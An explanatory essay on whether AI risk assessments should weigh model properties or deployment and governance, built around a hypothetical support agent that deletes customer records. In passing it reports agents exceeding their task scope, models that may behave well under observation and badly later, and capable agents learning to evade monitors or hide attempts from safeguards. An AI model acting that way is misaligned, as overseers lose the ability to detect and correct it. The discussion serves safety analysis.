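# Model properties versus governance and deployment in AI risk assessments

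## What is being weighed, and what weight can mean

An AI risk assessment is a structured judgement about what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. It informs a decision, such as whether to release a model or connect a chatbot to a customer database. The assessor can test what the trained model can do and what it tends to do. The assessor can also study the model's surroundings: the software and permissions it runs with, the people who supervise it, the company that built it and the law that binds that company. Nobody has time to study everything, so every assessment divides its effort between the model and its surroundings, and people disagree about how to divide it.

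The idea of risk behind this work comes from safety engineering. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) sets out two definitions that carry over to AI. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) described a risk by a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which underlies many product-safety standards, combines only the probability of harm and its severity. Kaplan and Garrick's definition is more useful here because it requires the assessor to write the scenario down. If the concern is that software deletes records, for example, the scenario must also state which records the software can reach and who would notice.

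The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, divides an assessment into identifying the risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. The analysis includes model evaluations, which test a model's capabilities or tendencies, usually before release. It also includes information that no test of the model would yield, such as past incidents and market trends. Other parts of the analysis include a detailed account of how harm could occur, an estimate of the risk, and monitoring after release.

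### Who assesses, and for which decisions

A developer that has trained a model has to decide whether to release it and with what protections. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a large review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes the "if-then" commitments that several developers have adopted. If tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, for instance, the developer tightens security and adds deployment controls, which are measures outside the model itself.

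A deployer puts a model into a product or into an organisation's work. One company can be both developer and deployer, but often the deployer buys access to somebody else's model and decides what to connect it to. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) places risk in the use of a system for a particular decision, not in the system itself, though this position is disputed. It proposes that deployers ask two questions when deciding how to use a model. The first is how much the system's output influences the decision compared with other evidence. The second is what would follow from a wrong decision, including how severe and probable the harm would be and whether anyone would detect the error in time.

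Regulators want to know whether a company has met its obligations. According to the European Commission, the Code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models. Auditors check a developer's or deployer's claims. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes a whole-system assessment for both auditors and developers, which would set a tolerable level of risk and guide the design towards it. Researchers, who do not approve releases, compare companies, collect incidents and build risk models that others may use.

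Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that the AI Act, California's law SB 53 and the voluntary commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit all call on developers of advanced AI to assess risks, but largely leave the method undefined. Assessors therefore have considerable freedom to decide how much of an assessment to devote to the model.

### The layers, from the inside out

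A hypothetical online retailer runs a support agent, an AI system that answers customers and acts on their accounts. The retailer pays an AI company for access to the model rather than training its own, and its engineers wrote the software around it. They gave the agent write access to the customer records so that it could correct addresses and close accounts. When a customer asks the agent to remove an old duplicate account, it issues a delete command with too broad a search condition and erases the records of 300 other customers.

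The trained model is central to the assessment, and it has three properties to examine. A capability is what the model can do when someone asks or induces it to try, such as writing a correct delete command for this kind of database. A propensity is what the model tends to do without a request for that behaviour, such as guessing rather than asking a question when an instruction is ambiguous, or deleting when deactivating would be enough. Reliability is how consistently the model performs, which an assessor might measure by repeating one request a thousand times and counting the errors. An appendix to the EU Code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, classes poor reliability as a propensity. Separating the two is useful in the retailer's case because a model that makes random errors needs a different fix from one that tends towards drastic action.

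An AI system is the model together with the software, tools and safeguards through which people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system. The system includes the harness, the software that runs the model on a task and supplies its instructions, memory and tools (many authors call it scaffolding). To assess the system, the assessor reads the retailer's standing instructions to the agent, looks at the code that passes the agent's commands to the database, and checks for a filter that stops any command affecting more than one customer. Jackson and colleagues use the system rather than the model alone as their unit of analysis because, they argue, most risk modelling would assess tools, scaffolding and interfaces along with the model.

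The next layer is the deployment, the system at work in a particular place. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, use a humanoid robot to show why it matters. In a care home the robot may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so a limit on its force matters most. In a factory the people at risk are mainly maintenance staff, who need to disable its autonomy before they start work. For the support agent, the assessor asks why permission to edit an address came with permission to delete an account, how often the retailer backs up its records, and whether any employee watches the agent's actions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) adds a search for knock-on failures in connected systems. If the retailer's billing software reads the same records, 300 missing customers may also mean 300 missing refunds. Users are part of this layer too, and *Overview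 of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) includes their training and technical knowledge in what risk management under the AI Act has to cover.

Deployments also change. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that a deployment may acquire tools or responsibilities after its first evaluation, which leaves the earlier findings incomplete. The retailer's agent might pass its tests in spring, when it can only read the records, and then receive write access in summer. The spring report would still be accurate about the model, but it would not cover what the agent could do with write access.

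Deployment factors are the setting and every part of the system except the model. Organisational factors concern how the companies work. At the retailer, an assessor would ask who approved the write access, whether an engineer objected, and whether a target for closing requests quickly discouraged anyone from adding a confirmation step. At the AI company, the assessor would ask how the test team is staffed, how releases are approved, and how the company handled complaints from earlier customers about overly broad deletions.

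The outermost layer is governance, which includes the laws, standards, regulators and auditors that bind organisations, as well as competition where it weakens these constraints. Governance questions include whether the law requires the retailer to report the loss, whether any standard for support software covers deletion rights, and whether the AI company shortened its testing because a rival was about to release. Deployment, organisational and governance factors together make up the surrounding factors, meaning everything outside the trained model that affects the risk.

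McDermid and colleagues divide the layers a little differently. They sketch a modular safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It has modules for the general-purpose model, for a model trained for one purpose and for the wider system, all within an ethical argument about matters such as fairness and who accepts the trade-offs. It has no separate layer for the organisation.

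### Three meanings of weight

The claim that an assessment puts too much weight on the model can mean several things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

Attention weight is the share of an assessment given to a factor. Anyone can measure it by counting pages, test hours, checklist items or points in a score, although these counts may disagree because a week of testing can end up as a single paragraph. Attention weight describes the assessor's work and doesn't show what causes harm.

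Causal weight is a factor's contribution to harm, and it is much harder to pin down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the support agent handles 100,000 requests a year and issues a wrong delete command in 1 of every 5,000. That makes 20 wrong commands. The permissions let all of them through, and the backups fail to restore the records in a quarter of cases, so 5 wrong commands a year end in permanent loss:

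100,000 × 1/5,000 × 1 × 1/4 = 5

Halving the model's error rate would reduce the losses to 2.5. Removing the permission to delete, completing the backups or eliminating the model's errors would each reduce them to zero. If a factor's share is the loss that would not have happened without it, the model's errors, the permission and the gap in the backups each account for all of the loss, and their shares add up to 300 per cent. A claim that the model contributed 40 per cent of the harm has no meaning until someone states a rule for dividing the harm among factors that multiply together.

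Such rules exist, but they are conventions. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposed method for tracking an AI system's risk over time, writes total risk as approximately the sum of a part for datasets, a part for hardware and a part for models and algorithms. The paper states that this split is for diagnosis and budgeting, and does not claim that the parts are causally independent or that their effects can be uniquely identified from the system's behaviour. The rating procedure determines which part each interaction between them is counted in. Deployment context and human oversight have no term in this first version, though the method allows for adding them. The three shares are therefore not a finding about where harm comes from, since a factor without a term cannot receive a share.

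Causal weight also depends on the comparison. If a hundred retailers use the same model for similar requests, and some lose many records while others lose none, the differences must come from permissions, checks, backups and the like, or from chance. If one retailer tries ten models in an unchanged set-up, the models make the difference. Both comparisons are sound, but neither shows that the factor it held constant is harmless.

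Responsibility weight is the share of the duty to act that falls on those who control a factor. It is a legal or moral judgement that causal facts inform but don't settle. A company may owe a duty because it alone can see a fault, because it can fix the fault cheaply, or because it signed a contract. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that harms are hard to trace to specific design choices and that responsibility is spread over model developers, application builders, deployers and users. The terms for these roles also vary. The report's glossary defines a developer as any organisation that designs, builds or adapts models or systems, which would make the retailer a developer too.

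The three weights can easily differ in the retailer's case. Say a consultant writes a 50-page assessment after the deletion, with 38 pages on tests of the model and 2 on permissions. The easiest remedy is in the 2 pages on permissions, and it is to remove the agent's right to delete and send such requests to an employee. One engineer could do this in an afternoon. *The Loss of Control Playbook* argues that tighter permissions, all else being equal, are likely to reduce the risk and severity of harm. The retailer cannot retrain the model, and the AI company might need months to do so and would probably still leave some errors.

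The consultant's 38 pages may still have been useful. Describing the permission takes one sentence, but finding an error that occurs once in 5,000 requests takes many trials, and without them the retailer might not have known that the permission was dangerous. The AI company also still has its duties, even though the retailer has an easy remedy. If a thousand other businesses use the same model, one repair by its developer could spare all of them the same accident, including those that never read their permission settings. The retailer's remedy also creates work, since employees now have to handle the deletions.

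### Where the boundary is unclear

All three weights depend on being able to tell a model property from a surrounding factor, which can be hard. One example is safety training, which is further training that makes a model less likely to cause harm. Managers at the AI company choose which behaviours to discourage, how much money to spend and when the result is good enough. Many companies write these choices into a behaviour specification, a document that sets out how the model should act and guides its training. These choices are organisational, but once training ends, their result is in the model. A reluctance to run bulk deletions is then a propensity, and a tester can measure it without knowing anything about the company. If the support agent's model lacks that reluctance, two investigators can both be right when one records a fault in the model and the other records a failure of management.

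Legal texts sometimes treat features of deployment as part of the model. In the glossary of the EU Code, Samwald and colleagues use "model" to cover different versions of the same model, including versions with access to different tools or with different safeguards. Their safety chapter applies to models and not to systems, yet it asks developers to consider, as far as they can foresee, the system architecture and other software into which a model may be integrated. The Code's list of risk sources helpfully classes the ability to use tools as a capability and access to tools as an affordance, a possibility for action that the set-up provides. The AI Act's *Recital 110 Systemic risks of general-purpose AI models* lists model reliability, autonomy and access to tools in a single sentence, without separating properties of the model from those of its deployment.

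A workable rule for measuring attention is to go by what the assessor examined. A test of whether the model refuses a bulk deletion counts towards the model, and a review of the budget for safety training counts towards the organisation. The rule does not resolve some cases, such as a capability score from a test with an elaborate harness, because the score reflects both the model and the harness and does not show how much each contributed.

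### What each kind of evidence can speak to

The table sorts evidence by kind rather than by publication, because one publication may contain several kinds. For example, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws its risk analysis from safety evaluations, incident statistics and expert assessments, and separately uses 22 indicators to examine how prepared 24 countries are to govern advanced AI. The evaluations can provide evidence about causes. The indicators record which institutions exist but cannot by themselves show how much harm those institutions prevent. In the table, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm.

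| Kind of evidence | Attention weight | Causal weight | Responsibility weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks, laws and standards | Yes: what they ask assessors to examine | No | Yes, where they name who must act |
| Surveys of experts and practitioners | Partly: what respondents report or favour | As opinion only | As opinion only |
| Tests of models, alone and in use | Only through the choice of what to test | Yes, for the factors the testers vary, under test conditions | No |
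| Scorecards of developers | Yes: how the points are divided | No | Partly: whom they grade, and for what |
| Collections of incidents | Partly: which details the records include | Weakly: patterns that depend on who reports what | Rarely |
| Investigations of single incidents | Partly: where the investigators looked | Yes, for that incident | Often, through findings of fault or recommendations |
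| Risk models | Yes: which factors have a term | Yes, if their assumptions hold | No |

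## Is safety a property of the model? The arguments

In March 2024, Princeton University computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) published the best-known case for looking beyond the model, *AI safety is not a model property*. They objected to an assumption they saw throughout the field, that a model is safe or unsafe in itself. This assumption leads companies to spend heavily on red teaming (attacking their own models to find weaknesses before release) and policymakers to look for an amount of training computation above which a model becomes dangerous. They argue that, with a few exceptions, a question about a model's safety is meaningful only if it specifies where and how the model will be used.

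### The missing-context argument

The same output can be harmless or harmful. A message with a close deadline and a request to open an attachment could be phishing, or it could come from a real colleague. The danger lies in the attachment, which the attacker has no reason to show to the model, so the model lacks the information it needs to distinguish the two. It can refuse to write such emails, which would also block ordinary marketing, or it can write them and sometimes help a criminal. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse belong where attackers use the output, which for phishing means email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses.

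Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules, are a separate problem that the essay describes as potentially fixable. The phishing attacker doesn't need a jailbreak, because writing a polite email breaks no rule and a model that followed its rules perfectly would still help.

Disinformation works in a similar way. The essay cites research in which true but misleading content increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false content did. A propagandist could ask a model that never writes falsehoods for accurate summaries of real news stories, then add the misleading frame.

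The essay's bioweapons example combines two claims. The first is that most questions on the way to a pathogen are ordinary biology, so a model could only be sure of not helping by refusing all bioengineering questions. This is the missing-context argument again, and it doesn't depend on how good the model is. The second is that the information is already online and the hard parts are obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the agent. Testers have to measure how much a model adds to a web search, or helps with the hard parts, for each new generation of models.

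The essay allows exceptions. Models should refuse to make sexual images of children, because these are harmful whatever anyone does with them. The essay originally also listed intimate images made without consent, but withdrew this after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person consented. The authors still think it reasonable for developers to block all nude images, because this would stop far less legitimate use than blocking all emails. By this reasoning, a defence inside the model is still possible when context is missing, but its drawbacks depend on how much legitimate use a blanket refusal would stop.

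The essay would change the purpose of model testing, but it does not call for less testing or specify how much is needed. It argues that red teams should build the most effective attack tools they can, so that defenders learn early what attackers will soon be able to do. It favours outside testers for this work because a developer that found its model could run a hacking campaign, and could not prevent it, would have to admit to releasing the model anyway. It also argues that developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of misuse, even though others control most of the defences.

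### From misuse to loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor developed the position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They reject the obvious remedy for missing context, giving the model more information about its users, because it would break the security principle of least privilege. Under that principle, each part of a system gets only the access its task requires. A model with access to everyone's personal data would also be a new target for thieves.

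Narayanan and Kapoor then turn to loss of control, which they divide into two steps. Growing capabilities may give AI systems more power, and powerful systems may escape human control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, which means shaping what the model tends to do. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can be prevented and want to limit the power that systems acquire. Their tools include audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a set threshold, and designs that make actions reversible. They give only a small role to human approval of every action, since reviewers would either approve actions without scrutiny or lose business to a less careful competitor.

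"AI as Normal Technology" also places the main defence against misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts against the intent of its developer or user, outside the model. It gives the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible, and argues that if the robot ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a consequential decision.

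This argument relies on organisations extending trust step by step and on bad tendencies appearing while the stakes are low, not on missing context. A model that behaved well under observation and badly later would break the second assumption. The essay acknowledges that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models, but treats it as an engineering problem, partly because defenders can inspect a model's internals.

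### O'Keefe's reply

Cullen O'Keefe's *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) answered the first essay two months later. O'Keefe agreed with many of its points but argued that safety can be a model property in a practical sense, in that the model is sometimes a sensible place to intervene. Other interventions belong in the system or the deployment. He argued that choosing where to intervene takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out either kind of intervention are unhelpful.

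The two sides are partly answering different questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's opening claim is about what one must know before calling something safe, while O'Keefe's is about where to act. For example, a lift is safe only for a certain load and with regular maintenance, but its manufacturer can still make it safer by fitting a stronger cable. The two sides mainly disagree about how much of the defence against misuse should lie outside models. Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of it to lie there, with few exceptions, while O'Keefe would decide case by case.

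The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* sets out the wider dispute. Supporters of controls on models argue that some outputs are harmful in themselves and that developers can prevent them most efficiently during development. Critics reply that such controls hold back useful applications and prevent little harm, and the paper finds many of their objections compelling. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) is closer to O'Keefe's view. It argues that controls on training data, on the model's learned weights and on the surrounding system each have characteristic failures when used alone, so it recommends combining them.

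### Misuse, accidents and unrequested harm

The missing-context argument is strongest for misuse by an attacker who can divide a job into pieces that look innocent. Even then, the company that hosts the model has some of the missing context. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an analyst reviewing an account may see hundreds of requests and may be able to compare them with a past attack. That is much easier than judging one email. This advantage disappears when people run an openly released model on their own computers, and the remaining protections are refusals trained into the model and defences in the wider world.

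How well those outer defences will hold is uncertain. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI could give cyberattackers the advantage, at least for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk. Attackers also don't have to wait for the slow organisational changes that delay ordinary business use of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan still prefer to strengthen the targets, because they think openly released models are only months behind the best closed ones and restrictions would delay attackers only briefly. If the targets stay weak, though, the case for also restricting what models can do is stronger than the 2024 essay suggests.

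Accidents have no attacker, and the 2024 essay claims only that its argument applies to them "less strongly". It says that studying models makes sense where people rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice, because the error rate matters directly. A failure can also depend on both the model and its deployment, as with a hospital tool for predicting sepsis made by the software company Epic. *AI as Normal Technology* recounts that the tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it had a clue that would arrive too late in practice. The flaw was in the model, but finding it required asking when each piece of information becomes available on a ward.

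The argument is weakest for agents that act harmfully without being asked, since nobody is hiding the purpose from them. An agent may have its instructions, the limits of its task and the files it has opened, and still exceed those limits. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reports that in a 2026 hacking incident involving a large group of AI agents, the agents recognised that the activity was out of scope. More context would not have prevented this. A stronger tendency to stop, which is a model property in O'Keefe's sense, might have prevented it, and so might tighter isolation.

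The system around a model still matters. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites studies in which models often complied with harmful requests more readily as agents than as chatbots. A refusal rate measured in conversation may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves with tools. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds that unsafe behaviour can emerge from tools, memory and repeated cycles of action even when the underlying model is well aligned.

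Researchers still dispute whether outer controls can compensate for a model with bad tendencies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied to the 2025 essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, where it denies that control without alignment is enough. Withholding a permission stops both careless and scheming agents, provided the permission system is secure. A monitor that reads the agent's explanations is less dependable, because a capable agent might learn what the monitor looks for. The case for outer controls is therefore stronger for hard limits on access than for safeguards that have to recognise bad behaviour.

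### Accidents as failures of control

Safety engineers worked on a version of this question long before language models existed. In the early 2000s, Nancy Leveson proposed STAMP, the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. Earlier approaches looked for human error, a failed component or a poor safety culture. According to *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), STAMP instead explains an accident as a failure to adequately control a system's state under the worst conditions its environment might bring.

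An analyst first lists the losses to avoid, then identifies the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under those conditions. The analyst turns each hazard into a constraint. For the retailer's support agent, one constraint might be that no single command may delete more than one customer's record. The analyst then draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what acts on each part of the system and what feedback they receive. It would show the agent, the database permissions, the staff who watch the agent, the manager who approved its access and any regulator.

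Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies this approach to AI and says that every controller needs a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the results and an accurate model of the process it controls. Accidents often happen when the controller's model of the process is wrong. The retailer's agent issued a command as though its search condition matched one account, when it matched hundreds. The manager's model may also have been wrong, if they believed the agent could only correct addresses. STAMP treats both errors as the same kind of fault at different levels of the organisation.

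Two car crashes show that an inquiry that stops at the vision software or a distracted operator can miss what the company could change. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing its path in Florida, and the driver died. US investigators found that the car's automation could not identify the lorry and that its design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its operator was looking at a phone. The investigators named the operator's failure as the probable cause, but listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors, and traced these to an inadequate safety culture.

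Leveson also warns that systems tend to drift towards higher risk as cost pressure weakens their safeguards. The retailer might skip a backup test in a busy month, then skip it every month. Testing the model would not reveal this, so STAMP calls for audits and reporting channels that continue after launch.

A further lesson is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety, since a system can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause harm. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, used this lesson to criticise the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. He welcomed its mention of system safety but objected that it dealt mainly with technical remedies. He argued that the field often confuses safety with model reliability, and that designers can build safety into systems but "never solely into AI models". That wording is compatible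 with O'Keefe's position, since it allows changing the model to be one of several controls.

It is unsettled how well STPA, the hazard-analysis method built on STAMP, transfers to AI. Everyone agrees that a plane crash is a loss, but Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, note that people disagree about which outcomes of AI are acceptable, and an analyst has to decide this before writing a constraint. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses STPA to study how people might lose control of AI. It reports that, in an earlier application to an AI system, STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. It also notes that if some future AI proved impossible to control, no effective control structure could exist, and modelling one might be of little value.

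### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues call the two traditions downstream and upstream safety. Downstream safety is the older practice of assessing a product in the setting where people will use it. Engineers start from a hazard, such as a syringe pump delivering the wrong dose, and trace it back to possible causes, such as a sticking valve. They then design the pump so that no single failure can produce the hazard. Upstream safety is the work that developers of general-purpose models do before anyone knows all the models' uses. They start from what a model can do, consider what could follow if nobody restrained it, and rely heavily on model evaluations.

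The starting points lead to different standards of evidence. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, sets critical levels for capabilities such as automating cyberattacks. A downstream approach does not class these capabilities as hazards, because their risk or benefit depends on the application. The paper, written in late 2024, also observes that jailbreaks often succeeded in tens of per cent of attempts, while downstream engineers may aim for at most one unsafe failure in a million operations. Whether that gap is alarming depends on how the model is used, which upstream frameworks largely leave out.

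The automotive standard ISO 26262 already lets engineers analyse a component without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One of the paper's authors advised on a flat electric motor that might drive each wheel separately, only the rear axle, or some combination. Covering every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual car. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor, so showing that it is safe in all of them would be correspondingly harder.

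Upstream work is still useful, according to the paper. Model testing reveals general ways of failing, such as performing badly when conditions differ from those in training. Downstream engineers can turn these into specific questions, for example whether a self-driving car trained on French roads would misread German signs. Upstream researchers can in turn learn from downstream engineers about common mode failures, in which supposedly separate safeguards fail in the same way at the same time. If a company uses one model to supervise another and both were trained on the same data, the supervisor may share the other model's blind spots.

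### Why causal weight has no single value

All these arguments lead to the question of how much of a risk comes from the model. That question has no single answer, even when every probability is known. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) reports Leveson's argument that the probabilities are unknowable, so she would resist putting a number on the model's share.

Take an invented case in which a model attempts a harmful act with probability 0.2 and its safeguards miss an attempt with probability 0.1. The risk is

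0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

As with the retailer's losses, removing either factor would remove all of the risk, so the two shares add up to 200 per cent.

An assessor can get shares that add up to 100 per cent by dividing only the excess over the risk under good practice. Suppose a good model would make the attempt with probability 0.05 and good safeguards would miss it with probability 0.02. The risk under good practice is then 0.001, and subtracting this from the actual risk of 0.02 gives an excess of 0.019. The assessor starts from good practice and moves each factor to its actual value, one at a time. The order affects the shares, because worsening the model adds little risk while the safeguards are still good and much more once they are poor. The Shapley method, from game theory, therefore averages over every possible order, of which there are two here.

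The table shows the model's share under this standard and under a second one that is stricter for the model (0.02) and more lenient for the safeguards (0.05).

| | Good practice: model 0.05, safeguards 0.02 | Good practice: model 0.02, safeguards 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under good practice | 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 | 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 |
| Risk added if the model changes first | (0.2 − 0.05) × 0.02 = 0.003 | (0.2 − 0.02) × 0.05 = 0.009 |
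| Risk added if the model changes second | (0.2 − 0.05) × 0.1 = 0.015 | (0.2 − 0.02) × 0.1 = 0.018 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.009 | 0.0135 |
| Model's share of the 0.019 excess | 47% | 71% |

The safeguards receive the remaining 53 or 29 per cent. The two columns differ only in the standard each side is expected to meet. The model, the safeguards, the risk and the total risk that good practice would allow are the same in both. Choosing perfection as the standard for both factors would not settle the split either, because the method would then give each factor half, whatever the actual probabilities.

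The calculation also assumes that an assessor can change one number without changing the other. But if a more capable model is better at hiding its attempts, the safeguards will miss more of them, so what looks like a safeguard failure is partly due to the model.

The share of a risk attributed to the model, whether 47 or 71 per cent, therefore depends on the chosen standard of good practice, and readers can't check it unless the assessor states that standard. Deciding what to fix often doesn't require knowing the share. Under the first standard, improving the model alone would reduce the risk from 0.02 to 0.005, and improving the safeguards alone would reduce it to 0.004. Decision-makers can compare those reductions with the cost of each improvement.

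## What published frameworks, laws and standards ask assessors to examine

The AI Risk Repository, a public database maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, provides the most extensive count of attention weight, covering the risks that published frameworks name. Laws and standards need closer reading because they impose duties as well as listing risks. A duty may apply because of one layer, such as the model, but require an assessment of another.

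### The AI Risk Repository

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents in *The AI risk repository*. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, an index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers for documents that classify AI risks. They also followed citations and asked experts for suggestions, which gave them 17,288 records in all. Software ranked the records by likely relevance so that the team could stop once further reading was unlikely to find anything useful. They screened 7,945 records, read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025 they had received another 122 suggestions and accepted 31.

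The team copied each document's risks into the database, keeping the original wording where possible. An entry may be a broad category, such as privacy, or a narrow one, such as leaking sensitive information. Each entry counts once, so a document that divides its subject finely has more influence on the totals. The version history in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) suggests that this effect is large. The first 43 documents supplied about 770 entries, an average of 18 each, while nine documents added in April 2025 supplied about 600, an average of 67 each. Those nine make up an eighth of today's documents but roughly a third of the entries.

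### Who causes a risk, and when

To sort the risks by cause, the team adapted a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who asked when an AI system becomes dangerous and whether the cause lies inside or outside the system. The distinction between inside and outside resembles the one between model properties and surrounding factors, but the coders could not make it work. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier preprint of the study that the team revised in 2025, reports that the coders found "cause" too broad to apply. They noticed that they were mostly recording who acted, so they asked about the actor instead. They later changed "actor" to "entity" because an expert pointed out that a tool can be involved in harm without being an actor.

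The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines a causal taxonomy with three parts. Entity records whether the risk comes from a decision or action by an AI system or by humans. Intent records whether the harm is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. Timing records whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. The team took deployment to mean use by end users and not only by developers. Each part has an "other" option for mixed or unclear cases.

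The coding depends heavily on how an author phrases a warning. For example, two frameworks could describe the accident at the online retailer differently. If one warns that support agents may delete customer records by mistake, the coders would record an AI system as the cause, an unintentional outcome and a time after deployment. If the other warns that businesses give support agents more access than they need, the coders would record a human cause.

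In the 2026 paper, AI systems account for 42 per cent of the risks and humans for 38 per cent. Intentional and unintentional outcomes each account for 35 per cent. Far more risks arise after deployment (62 per cent) than before it (13 per cent). The team could code 1,480 of the 1,725 entries in this way. When the Repository first appeared in 2024, ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported 51 per cent for AI and 34 per cent for humans, with 10 per cent of risks arising in development and 65 per cent in deployment. The team has since added 31 documents, so the change may only reflect a different collection and doesn't show that authors have changed their minds.

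### Why the shares do not measure the layers

An AI system's actions may depend on its tools and permissions as well as on the model, so the 42 per cent does not measure attention to the model alone. The 38 per cent attributed to humans does not measure attention to the model's surroundings either, because it consists largely of deliberate acts. In the 2025 version of the preprint, the most common combination was a human acting intentionally after deployment, at 18 per cent of all risks. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to deceive people would fall into this category.

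The preprint's figures add up to about 23 per cent for intentional human acts and 11 per cent for unintentional ones. Unintentional human acts before deployment, which would include many careless decisions by developers, make up only 4 per cent. The frameworks therefore cover the misuse of AI much more than they cover building or managing it badly.

The timing figures don't measure attention to deployment factors either. In the preprint, 85 per cent of the entries on false or misleading information place the risk after deployment, but 90 per cent attribute it to the AI system. A chatbot's invented answer causes harm only when somebody uses the chatbot, even if the fault was in the model from the start.

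Coding AI as the cause can also hide a human decision. The preprint attributes 70 per cent of the entries on unfair discrimination to AI systems and 15 per cent to humans, but its description of this risk says that humans program the systems, provide the training data and decide how to process it. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that some authors may have meant to hold developers responsible but wrote that "the model generates" the harm, and the coders followed the wording.

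The 2026 paper adds that many risks arise from interactions between human decisions and the behaviour of AI systems, and that existing frameworks rarely analyse these interactions. Slattery and colleagues nevertheless suggest that regulators could use the causal taxonomy to choose interventions, with training requirements for risks attributed to humans and technical standards for those attributed to AI. This suggestion treats the attention given to humans or AI as a measure of their responsibility for the risks, without evidence about what causes them. If a biased hiring tool reflects a manager's choice of data, a rule about choosing data may work better than a technical standard, even though the database attributes the risk to AI.

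### How often governance appears

The Repository's second scheme, the domain taxonomy, sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Two subdomains directly concern governance factors. Governance failure covers regulation and oversight that are too weak or too slow, and competitive dynamics covers races that lead developers or states to release unsafe systems. The table compares these two with five subdomains from the domain of AI system safety, failures and limitations, and with the subdomain of overreliance and unsafe use, which concerns users. The figures come from the 2025 version of the preprint, which covered 1,612 risks and 65 documents.

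| Subdomain | Share of risks | Share of documents | Attributed to AI | Attributed to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals | 7% | 48% | 72% | 9% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% | 25% | 91% | 7% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 9% | 56% | 66% | 19% |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 3% | 33% | 53% | 20% |
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 5% | 70% | 7% |
| Governance failure | 4% | 30% | 18% | 57% |
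| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 4% | 32% | 22% | 45% |

The AI system safety domain, which has six subdomains, accounts for 26 per cent of the risks and appears in 75 per cent of the documents. Two governance subdomains, governance failure and competitive dynamics, together account for about 5 per cent of the risks. Comparing six subdomains with two exaggerates the neglect of governance. Individually, governance failure appears in slightly more documents than dangerous capabilities, even though much of the testing of advanced models concentrates on dangerous capabilities. Lack of capability or robustness, the everyday problem of systems that don't work well enough, appears in nearly twice as many documents as governance failure.

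The socioeconomic and environmental domain, which includes governance failure and competitive dynamics, appears in 76 per cent of the documents. Most of the domain concerns effects on society, such as lost jobs, inequality and pollution. A document that mentions only the electricity use of data centres counts towards the 76 per cent, so the figure does not measure how many documents discuss governance.

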